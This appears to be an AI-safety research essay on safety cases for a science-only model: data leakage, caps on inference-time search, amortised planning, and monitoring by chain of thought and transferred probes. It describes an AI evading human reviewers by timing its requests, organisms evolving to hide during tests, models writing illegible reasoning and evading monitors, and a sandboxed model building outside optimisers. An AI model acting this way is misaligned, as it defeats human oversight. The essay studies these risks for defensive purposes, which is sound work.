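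Each distance puts the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three such circles usually meet at a single point. Surprisingly, the model combined the distances during training, even though they appeared in separate examples. It sometimes identified the city this way even when it couldn't do so with all the examples in its prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that more capable models may be better at recovering facts that a filter has removed.

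Later experiments found similar abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites work in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to produce, and studies whether models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later.

Successive drafts of scientific reports could give a science-only model scattered hints about humans. If a filter removed every reviewer comment but left the drafts, a model could compare thousands of them and infer which errors reviewers catch and which they let through.

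The model in the Paris experiment, though, had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a number to it. A science-only model that solved the same puzzle would locate the city without learning what a city is. The experiment shows that deleting explicit statements of a fact isn't enough to hide it from a model that has learned a lot about the subject, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has learned almost nothing about people.

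Language models trained only on old texts offer a way to distinguish leaked knowledge from inferred knowledge. Suppose developers train a model only on books from before 1900. A scanned novel from 1850 may still include later information in a modern preface. If the model knows the name of a politician born in 1920, the name must have leaked, because nobody could infer it from earlier events. If the model expects aircraft to become important in war, it may have inferred this from what people wrote in the 1890s. Developers of a science-only model could use both kinds of question. Questions about reviewers' names would reveal leaks in the filter, and questions about how reviewers usually behave would test for both leaks and inference.

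### The falling apple

All these experiments involve models much weaker than those a safety case may have to cover. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a far better reasoner could infer from very little. In a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, some stars begin to change in brightness, and the changes turn out to be a message from outside the universe. Scientists study the message and learn far more than its senders expect. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

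The pseudonymous writer titotal disputes this in the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Suppose the apple has fallen by 0, 1 and 4 units in the three frames. A constant acceleration fits these positions exactly, but some constant acceleration would fit any three positions, so we can't even determine from the apple's path whether its acceleration is constant.

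Newton's theory and general relativity also make almost the same prediction here. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction is around one part in a billion. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped in the first frame falls about 2 centimetres by the third, so the two predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. Newton's law is shorter and easier to compute, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations should choose it.

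Defenders of the story can reasonably reply that Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every short program that might have produced the images. A program for general relativity might take up less than a kilobyte, while a few detailed images contain megabytes, including evidence from the light and the grass. But a kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, far more than any real machine could try.

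For a safety case, it matters whether a model can confirm a hypothesis or only think of it. A model can easily consider both that reviewers trust long reports and that they distrust them, but it needs evidence to tell which is true. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a reviewer have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. If both answers to each question are equally likely, a model needs 20 bits of information to identify the right combination, and the limit on mutual information means it can get those bits only from its data.

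But 20 bits is very little information, and ten million leaked tokens could easily contain it. Titotal's objection therefore helps a developer only if the relevant information is absent from the data. If it is present but scattered, Yudkowsky is right that a better reasoner could extract more of it, so the developer shouldn't assume the model will miss it.

The people in the story work out the aliens' physics from the first message, but they learn about the aliens' psychology later, by communicating with them. They then use that knowledge to persuade the aliens to give them internet access. For a science-only model, the corresponding danger would come from what users tell it after training.

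### Which claim survives

The claim that a model can make only limited inferences about humans can support a safety case, but how well depends on the model's training data. If the data include scientific prose and code, confidence in the claim should be low, because the model would probably learn enough about people in general to attempt simple persuasion, even if it knew little about any particular person.

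The claim is much more plausible for a model trained only on physical measurements, molecular structures and formal proofs, and graded automatically. Such a model probably couldn't predict reviewers' decisions much better than a simple rule could. Confidence of 80–90% seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. In Barrett and colleagues' example, each part of a seven-part safety case needed 99.3%. The 80–90% estimate also applies only until people start giving the trained model information about themselves.

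Developers could raise this confidence by adding human text back in known amounts. They would train one copy of the model on their most carefully filtered data, and others on the same data plus 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens about people. Each copy would predict which of two reports real reviewers had approved. The developers would look for the smallest addition that let a copy beat simple rules such as "choose the longer report". They would need to repeat this with larger models, which would presumably need less added text to beat those rules.

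They could then compare that amount with an estimate of how much the filter had missed. If they checked 300,000 randomly chosen tokens in context and found none about people, they could be 95% confident, by the same arithmetic as for harmful plans, that a trillion-token set contained fewer than ten million such tokens. If 100 million added tokens didn't help a copy to predict reviewers, the developers would have a tenfold margin. If one million did help, they would need a better filter, and would have to check at least three million tokens to show that it was good enough.

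Checking tokens wouldn't reveal subtler traces, such as the steps that authors skip in proofs. To help find these, developers should test the copy with no added text once after its original training and again after further training on permitted scientific data. Such further training brought back some of the missing ability in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. If the copy beats the simple rules in either test, the filtered data already contain too much about people.

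## Whether limiting search at inference limits what the model can plan

A model that has picked up some knowledge of people might still do little harm with it if it considers only a few plans. The claim about few options therefore relies on capping how many plans a system compares and how many steps each plan has. The cap gives a mathematical guarantee, but only about search while the model is in use, and training may already have done much of the searching.

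### What a cap guarantees

Developers can cap

- the number of samples, meaning candidate answers that the system draws before it picks one,
- the length of reasoning, meaning how much text the model writes before it answers,
- the depth of tree search, in which the system builds a plan in stages and keeps the best continuation at each stage, and
- the number of repeated calls by users or other programs.

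Samples are the easiest to analyse. Suppose each sample is harmful with probability p, and the system draws n of them and picks one. It can pick a harmful plan only if at least one of the n is harmful. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so

P(selected plan is harmful) ≤ np

If p is one in a billion and n is 1,000, the system picks a harmful plan at most one time in a million. This is true for any selection rule, even one that picks a harmful plan whenever there is one.

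Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the exact probabilities for a system that keeps the highest-scoring sample. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than plan y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two plans have the same score, the system picks y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

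because all n samples must score no higher than y, but they can't all score lower. A harmful plan with the best possible score has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, which gives the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or almost np when np is small. A harmful plan with a middling score becomes rarer instead. Picking the best of ten makes it about 50 times less likely than drawing a single sample. So more search filters out mediocre harmful plans and multiplies the ones that score brilliantly.

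More search can also make results worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that picking the best of many samples leads to reward hacking, an instance of Goodhart's law. Some cap on search would therefore be sensible even if nobody worried about catastrophes.

Tree search needs a much tighter cap than the number of samples suggests. Suppose a system builds a plan in six stages and keeps the best of ten continuations at each. It draws only 60 continuations, but each stage can make a particular continuation up to ten times as likely, so over six stages a complete harmful plan can become up to 10⁶ times as likely. If the plan's probability without search, p, is one in a billion, the bound is one in a thousand. With nine stages the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. Beirami and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling in effect scores exponentially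 many complete answers.

No such simple formula exists for the length of reasoning. In 10,000 tokens, a model may propose a plan, find a flaw in it and revise it many times, and it's unclear how many separate samples that is equivalent to. The safest approach is probably to count the reasoning and its answer together as one sample, and to measure p at the reasoning length the model will use in deployment.

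The risk of a harmful plan grows with the number of calls. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a system that answers a million calls a day will produce about one such plan a day.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a similar bound for a kind of agent she calls a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

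If q is 0.1, the quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody thought to measure that harm. In general, the limit is 1/q times. Picking the best of n samples makes any one output at most n times as likely, so it has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

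Repetition is a problem here too. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses six actions in a row can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes that costs are independent.

Both bounds limit how much worse the system can be than its base distribution, but not how bad that distribution is. When the base is human behaviour, we have long experience of how often people do terrible things. A science-only model can't use human behaviour as its base, so its base is the trained model itself. If training has already raised p to one in a hundred, the bound for picking the best of 100 samples is 1, which rules nothing out.

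### How well anyone can measure p

Developers would need about three billion samples with no harmful plan among them to show directly, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in a billion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a method for language models that needs fewer samples. They alter a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, draw samples from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it.

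For example, suppose 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 50. The original model's estimated probability of producing a harmful sample is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size with 500 samples.

Their results also show how misleading a small test can be. When the researchers sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If rewording a question raises p from one in a billion to one in a million, the bound for 1,000 samples rises from one in a million to one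 in a thousand.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test to forecast behavior over up to 1,000 times as many queries. This would help with the number of calls, but neither method helps with unforeseen harms, because someone has to define the harm in advance.

### Search that training has already done

The main objection to the cap is that search can be amortised. If training has stored the results of a search in the model's weights, the model can produce them without searching again.

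*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a network with 270 million parameters trained to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine that searches through future moves. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in positions taken from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years.

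The network scores each legal move, and the system plays the highest-scoring one without looking at any later positions. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it wasn't just remembering answers.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so this system typically compares 30 one-step plans. A cap of n = 30 and k = 1 would usually allow it to play at full strength. The cap would describe the system accurately, but we could infer very little from it about how well the system plays.

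### Planning inside a single pass

A network might also search internally while it computes one output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which suggests moves without an outside search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy. Interventions on the network showed that it used this information to choose its move.

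*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. The depth of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so it doesn't always decide the move.

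In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found more elaborate planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned to plan without being given a model of how the puzzle works. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent's actions by changing the plan inside the network.

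The Sokoban agent also played better when it had extra rounds of internal computation before moving. Those rounds produce no text or moves, so a cap on outputs wouldn't limit them. A language model that reasoned in its hidden states instead of in writing could avoid a token limit in the same way, so the cap would have to limit computation as well as text.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes the word to appear and shapes the words before it. They had models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest Qwen-3 model they examined internally, with 14 billion parameters, represented "accountant" in advance and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". Suppressing the representation made "an" less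 likely. The smallest models always wrote "a".

Rhyming couplets require planning over a whole line, and even the larger Qwen3 models did little of that. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" first and write the line to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models, but Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion didn't use it there.

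The open language models in these studies plan a few words ahead without writing anything down, which is far from planning to deceive a laboratory. But this ability grows with scale, and the studies don't cover the most capable systems of 2026. A safety case also can't treat the absence of internal planning as proof that a cap on search works, because a model that recognises good moves doesn't need to look ahead. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, might not look ahead at all.

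### Moving compute from inference to training

Developers can deliberately move search from inference into training. They draw 1,000 answers to each question, keep the best, and train the model to give that answer on the first attempt. After enough of this training, one sample from the new model is roughly as good as the best of 1,000 from the old one. Beirami and colleagues cite several methods for this kind of distillation, and the developers of Llama 2 used a version of it.

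Training new models on search results can remove the guarantee a cap provides, even if the system never exceeds the cap. Suppose the original model produces harmful plans with probability one in a billion, and those plans score best. If a new model perfectly imitates the best of 1,000 samples, it produces harmful plans with probability about one in a million. A second round raises that to about one in a thousand. If the developers then deploy this model with a cap of 1,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful plan is 1, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

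AlphaZero's training works somewhat like this. Its network learns to imitate the results of a search, then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. Ordinary reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring behaviour more likely over many updates, though developers can't easily say how many samples each update is equivalent to.

Developers have a commercial incentive to move compute this way, because they pay for the search once and every user benefits. A tight cap at inference would strengthen that incentive. A safety case should therefore estimate p on the fully trained model, and developers should repeat the estimate after any further training.

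### Models that create other models

Hubinger's worry that a sandboxed model could build other models that think outside the sandbox also applies to a cap on search. Suppose an engineer asks a science-only model for software to run a chemical plant. The model considers only two designs and writes 50 lines of code. The code trains a controller on plant data, including when operators respond to alarms, and the controller searches millions of settings. The science-only model has stayed within its cap and has never reasoned about the operators.

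Hubinger sees this as one case of a general problem. Developers' guarantees about a model don't automatically extend to models that it finds or builds, and he thinks this is especially troublesome for STEM AI.

MIRI discusses a related worry that an agent aiming only for good enough results might build a maximiser, because that is one easy way to get them. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser is very rare in its base distribution. That defence probably fails for a science-only model, because writing optimisation software is a normal part of engineering. Developers would have to make the cap cover any program the model writes, or stop the system from running those programs. The cap doesn't apply if people run them elsewhere.

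Hubinger also doubts that one can cleanly separate predicting from optimising. A model asked which action would best achieve a goal probably has to run some kind of optimisation to answer. Chemists would often ask such questions, for example "Which catalyst gives the highest yield?"

### Deception without a concept of deception

Another problem is what Nate Soares of MIRI calls "deep deceptiveness". He argues that an AI can arrive at deception by combining general problem-solving techniques, none of which is deceptive by itself.

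He gives the example of an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it not to think deceptive thoughts. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays, which happen because people are reviewing them, and it treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. When its attempts to think about the reviewers directly fail, it translates the situation into an abstract network of points and links, a technique that has worked on other problems, and searches the network for a way to avoid the delays. It finds that it can avoid them by sending the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen short ones. This gets the long instructions past the reviewers, although the AI never set out to deceive anyone.

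Soares says the details of his story are implausible and that real systems would reason in stranger ways. A cap on search at inference might stop the AI in the story, because it reasons at length and uses brute-force search. But the plan it finds is short, and a model that had learned to schedule laboratory work from thousands of examples might suggest it immediately.

A science-only model would only need to know that some requests take longer than others, not what a reviewer is. The data claim might therefore not rule out this kind of evasion, even if the model knew nothing else about people.

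An experiment with simulated organisms shows that deception can arise without planning. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his organisms replicated. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test, stop replicating during it, and start again when he released them. Because evolution had done the searching, a cap on how many plans each organism could consider would have made no difference.

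### Whether a predictor has less to amortise

Soares suggests that one possible solution is to build an AI with goals that deception wouldn't in fact help it achieve. This suggests a reply to the objection about amortised search. A model is less likely to store long plans in its weights if training never rewards it for what happens many steps later.

Suppose a model learns to predict a series of laboratory measurements. After each prediction, it receives the real measurement, regardless of what it predicted. It can't make later measurements easier to predict by giving a misleading answer now, so training doesn't reward it for steering events. The Sokoban agent's reward, by contrast, depends on getting all the boxes onto their targets many moves later.

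Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that long-term goals are very unlikely to appear during pre-training, when a model mostly learns to predict data. He thinks the same of situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model in training or in use. Without either, a model would have little reason to plan against its developers.

This reply works well for a model that predicts physical measurements, but it is weaker when the data come from a search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network only to predict, with no reward for winning, yet it learned to play at grandmaster level because the evaluations it predicted came from Stockfish. Mathematical proofs and published syntheses also result from long searches by people, and a model that predicts them well will store some of that planning.

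Training data from people's searches is fairly reassuring. Chemists who publish a synthesis have usually avoided methods that poison their colleagues, so imitating them is closer to Taylor's example of a base distribution of human actions. Output from an automated search that optimised only for yield doesn't offer that reassurance. Developers could exclude it from the training data, although it may be hard to recognise.

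The reply also applies mostly to narrow models, because a general science-only reasoner would probably need a great deal of reinforcement learning, or the evolution-like search that Garrabrant and Shah expect. Those methods can store the results of enormous searches in the weights.

### The cost of the cap

Current AI systems do much of their best mathematical and scientific work by reasoning at length and trying many approaches, so a model with a tight cap on search, limited to short answers and a few samples, would probably do much worse at this work.

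Chess gives a rough idea of how much a model loses without search. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it chose moves with its value network alone and 2858 when it also ran 400 search simulations per move. By the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 93% against the version without it. Leela was still very strong without search, but chess is a single game with fixed rules, which training can cover unusually well. Research problems vary much more, so inference-time search may be harder to replace in research.

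The cost also depends on how rare good ideas are compared with harmful ones. If a sample is useful with probability s, a system needs about 3/s samples for a 95% chance of finding a useful one. The bound on harm is then 3p/s. Suppose p is one in a billion:

| Useful answers | Samples needed | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3% |

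Capping search at inference therefore does little harm to routine work, but it severely hinders the kind of discovery that makes a science-only model attractive.

For many tasks, though, later samples add little. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n samples beats a single sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises this limit from 99.0% to 99.9% but makes the bound on harm ten times as large. The limit doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is, which may matter more in research.

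Developers could set different caps on search for different tasks. They could allow much more search in a system that outputs only formal proofs, which a program then checks, than in one that proposes chemical processes for people to run. A wrong proof fails the check, and a correct one is much less likely to harm anyone than a chemical process is.

### What the cap can still support

The original claim about few options is too strong, because a short search can return a plan that took an enormous search to find. A weaker version survives:

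> On the kinds of input tested, the final model produces a harmful plan of a specified type with probability at most p per sample, and everything the system does at inference makes this at most N times as likely.

Here N has to include retries, branching, repeated calls and any programs the model writes and runs. The claim doesn't depend on whether the model's concepts resemble human ones. But it belongs in the control part of a safety case, because the developer's cap offers no protection if someone copies the weights and draws a billion samples.

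The bound is currently weak. If developers can show that p is at most one in 10,000, and N is 100, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million with the same N would require p to be at most one in 100 million, which would take about 300 million clean samples to show directly. The claim is therefore much more useful for limiting how much inference can increase the risk than as evidence that the system is safe.

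Researchers could test how quickly amortised search weakens a cap on search at inference by building a simulated laboratory that scores chemical plans on yield and secretly records a hazard that the score ignores. Suppose one in a million of the first model's plans is hazardous and scores very well. The researchers would train a second model to imitate the best of 1,000 plans from the first, and a third to imitate the best of 1,000 from the second, then draw single plans from each. If the rate of hazardous plans rose to nearly one in a thousand in the second model and more than half in the third, a cap at inference would only delay the harm. If the rate stayed near one in a million, distillation would be much less dangerous than the bound allows.

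A second experiment could test the reply about predictors. Researchers would train models of several sizes, some to predict measurements and others with rewards for results many steps later. Each model would have to give the first move of a puzzle immediately, and a wrong move would make a solution k steps away impossible. If the predictors looked only one or two steps ahead at every size, while larger reward-trained models looked further ahead than smaller ones, developers would have good reason to leave long-horizon rewards out of training. If larger predictors also looked further ahead, leaving out those rewards wouldn't be enough, and developers could infer little from a limit on k about how far a large model can plan.

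## Whether a monitor can read a science-only model

A cap on search can't stop a model from producing a harmful plan that training has already stored in its weights. A monitor might still catch the plan, or the reasoning behind it, before anyone acts on the plan. It could read the model's outputs, its written reasoning, and the internal states that produce both.

An ordinary language model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for bad intentions. A science-only model may not write any reasoning that a person can follow, so its monitor would have to rely much more on outputs and internal states.

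### Outputs and formal proofs

Checking outputs doesn't require understanding the model's concepts. A program can compare each proposed molecule with a list of known poisons, however the model arrived at it. But the program finds only the dangers on its list, and it can't detect whether the model tailored a design to its reviewers.

Developers could also ask for formal proofs. A valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter how the model found it. For example, developers could require a model that designs a chemical reactor to prove, from a given set of equations, that the pressure never exceeds 20 bar. People still have to choose the equations, and if they leave out a side reaction that releases gas, the reactor can burst even though the proof is valid.

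A proof also doesn't record why the model chose a design. If ten designs all keep the pressure below 20 bar, the model could pick the one whose other flaws its reviewers are most likely to miss, and the proof about pressure would still be valid. Proofs can therefore replace written reasoning as evidence that a design meets a stated requirement, but not as a way to detect thoughts about people.

### Written reasoning without a human language

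Many current language models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a monitor can often learn something from these steps.

One reason is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer computes one token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in further steps, the model has to output it as text and then process that text as input. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text.

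The other reason is that people can usually understand the text, because a model trained on human writing strongly tends to use words as people do, even in its own notes.

A science-only transformer would also have to write down intermediate results, but it would have no human language to write them in. If it had learned only from formulas, molecules and measurements, its notes might be strings of chemical symbols used in ways unrelated to chemistry. Korbak and colleagues consider that a model could give its tokens completely different meanings, and they rely on habits learned from human text to prevent this in current models. They warn that these habits may weaken when developers reward a model only for correct answers. A science-only model, trained without human text, would not have these habits.

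*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, roughly whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Notes in a private code might have full coverage but no legibility.

A model trained on scientific prose could write out its reasoning in English, which a monitor could read. But the model would also learn a good deal about people from that prose, which would undermine the developers' claim that its training data reveals little about them.

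Written reasoning, where it exists, is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of the company's previous model and less likely to include incriminating information. Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company still concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

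Developers could also train a second model to translate the first one's notes into readable text, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests for models whose reasoning people can't read. The translator could know a lot about people, as long as nothing it wrote reached the science-only model. However, a translator that is good at English can write a fluent account of the notes even when the account is wrong. Developers would have to test the translation by changing the notes. For example, if the translator is right that some notes compare two catalysts by cost, changing the symbols it translated as cost should change which catalyst the science-only model picks.

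The roadmap also requires evidence that a model can't cause a catastrophe through reasoning it never writes down. Researchers have found planning inside chess and Sokoban networks, which makes this hard to assume.

### Reading internal states with probes

A linear probe is a simple way to look for a concept in a model's internal states. It multiplies each number in the state h by a weight and adds up the results:

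score = w · h

Developers choose the weights w so that the score is high when the concept is present and low when it isn't. They then set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, (2 + u, u) when the input mentions a person and (u, u) when it doesn't, where u is a random disturbance between −5 and 5. The first number alone is a poor guide to which kind of input it was, because u varies by much more than 2. But weighting the numbers by (1, −1) and adding them cancels u, which leaves a score of exactly 2 for inputs that mention a person and 0 for the rest.

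The best weights for detecting a concept may therefore differ from the direction in which the concept changes the state, which here is (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, they measured how well various directions detected the concept and how much adding each direction to the model's internal state changed its behaviour, which is called steering. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detection wasn't the best for steering. So if a probe for people works but adding its direction to the state does little, developers shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

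Google now uses probes in Gemini that draw on work by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model that checked every request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The cost is so low because the probes use internal states that the monitored model has already computed.

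Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can fail when inputs differ from the training examples. For instance, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common kind of probe averages its score over all tokens, so a few suspicious tokens count for less in a longer prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text instead. A science-only model might represent a reviewer only briefly during a long calculation, so its monitor would need a similar method.

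### Moving a probe to an unfamiliar model

To train a probe that detects when a model is thinking about people, developers need examples of such thinking, and a science-only model isn't supposed to provide any. If models converge on similar concepts, developers might be able to train the probe on a reference model that has learned about people, then transfer it to the science-only model.

Let h be an internal state of the science-only model. Developers fit a matrix M that turns h into an approximation of the reference model's state for the same input, and then apply the reference model's probe w:

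w · (Mh) = (Mᵀw) · h

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for the science-only model, with weights Mᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between their three language models in this way. They fitted each map on neutral text, without truthfulness or sentiment labels. They measured performance by the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for a useless probe. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe scored 90%, a transferred probe that kept 85% of those 40 points above chance would score 84%. Steering directions mostly transferred less well.

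*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a language model with 70 million parameters to a related one with 160 million. The transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification tasks. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into many separate features, didn't transfer without further training. A probe for one concept may therefore be easier to transfer than a complete inventory of what a model represents.

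*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* probably offers the best evidence that a monitor could read a model that has never read text. It fitted a rotation between language models and image classifiers on fewer than 600 object names, and the rotation carried over to 120 objects left out of the fit. Between language models, a rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. But the image classifiers had seen all 120 objects in training, whereas a science-only model should never have seen people.

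The map could also fail because of the inputs used to fit it. If developers used only molecules and crystals, the reference model's score for "about a person" would be low and nearly constant, and the map would learn to predict that. The transferred probe would then give low scores to everything, including inputs about people. Neutral text avoids this problem for truthfulness and sentiment, presumably because it varies in both.

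Developers would therefore have to include some inputs about people when they fit the map. They could run these inputs through a copy of the science-only model without training it on them. But if the model responds to them all only as unfamiliar input, the probe may learn to detect unfamiliarity instead of people.

### Coarse and fine agreement

A single correspondence between a model's concepts and ours that works fairly often is enough to refute the alienness claim, which holds that the model's concepts are unusable to us. Monitoring requires much more convergence, because a monitor needs a correspondence that works nearly every time, including on very rare inputs.

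*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted linear maps between five models on 128 inputs, then used each map to pick out the matching item from 32 new ones. Depending on the pair of models, the maps were right 70–97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best result was between a transformer and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. This would seriously weaken any safety case that relies on a model having alien concepts. But a monitor that was wrong 3–30% of the time with only 32 items to choose from wouldn't be dependable.

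Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If a monitor is right about 99.9% of inputs but wrong about the one in a thousand that involve a reviewer, it scores very well on a general test while missing all the cases it is meant to catch.

Fine-grained similarity between models matters for ordinary inputs too, because an alarm goes off only when a score crosses a threshold. Earlier studies found that models match fairly well in which items they place close together but much less in the distances between them. A transferred probe might therefore rank inputs correctly but give scores that are all too high or too low.

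Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, saw this happen when developers merely updated a model. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied it to the updated model with the same threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in one group. In a second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so testing the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

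A fairly small change in scores can have this effect. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the same threshold flags about 15% of the harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim could fix the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. Developers of a science-only model could do the same, since they would have plenty of harmless scientific work. But resetting the threshold doesn't measure how many real cases the monitor misses. A probe moved between separately trained models would also have to work across a much bigger change than an update.

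Moderate convergence between the model's concepts and human ones is the worst case for a developer. The developer can no longer claim that the model's concepts are alien, and a transferred monitor would still be unreliable. Current evidence seems to fit this case best.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A monitor that relies on human concepts can't look for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero is a good test of how serious this limitation is, because it plays chess better than any human and learned without human games. After *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for concepts that players already knew, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that were new to them.

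AlphaZero searches many possible lines of play from each position. Schut and colleagues compared the line it ranked highest with lines it ranked lower, and looked for a direction in its internal states that distinguished them. They treated each direction they found as a possible concept.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. First, they tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving the concept, could learn the concept from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from AlphaZero's internal states on human games as from those on its own games.

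Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
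| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

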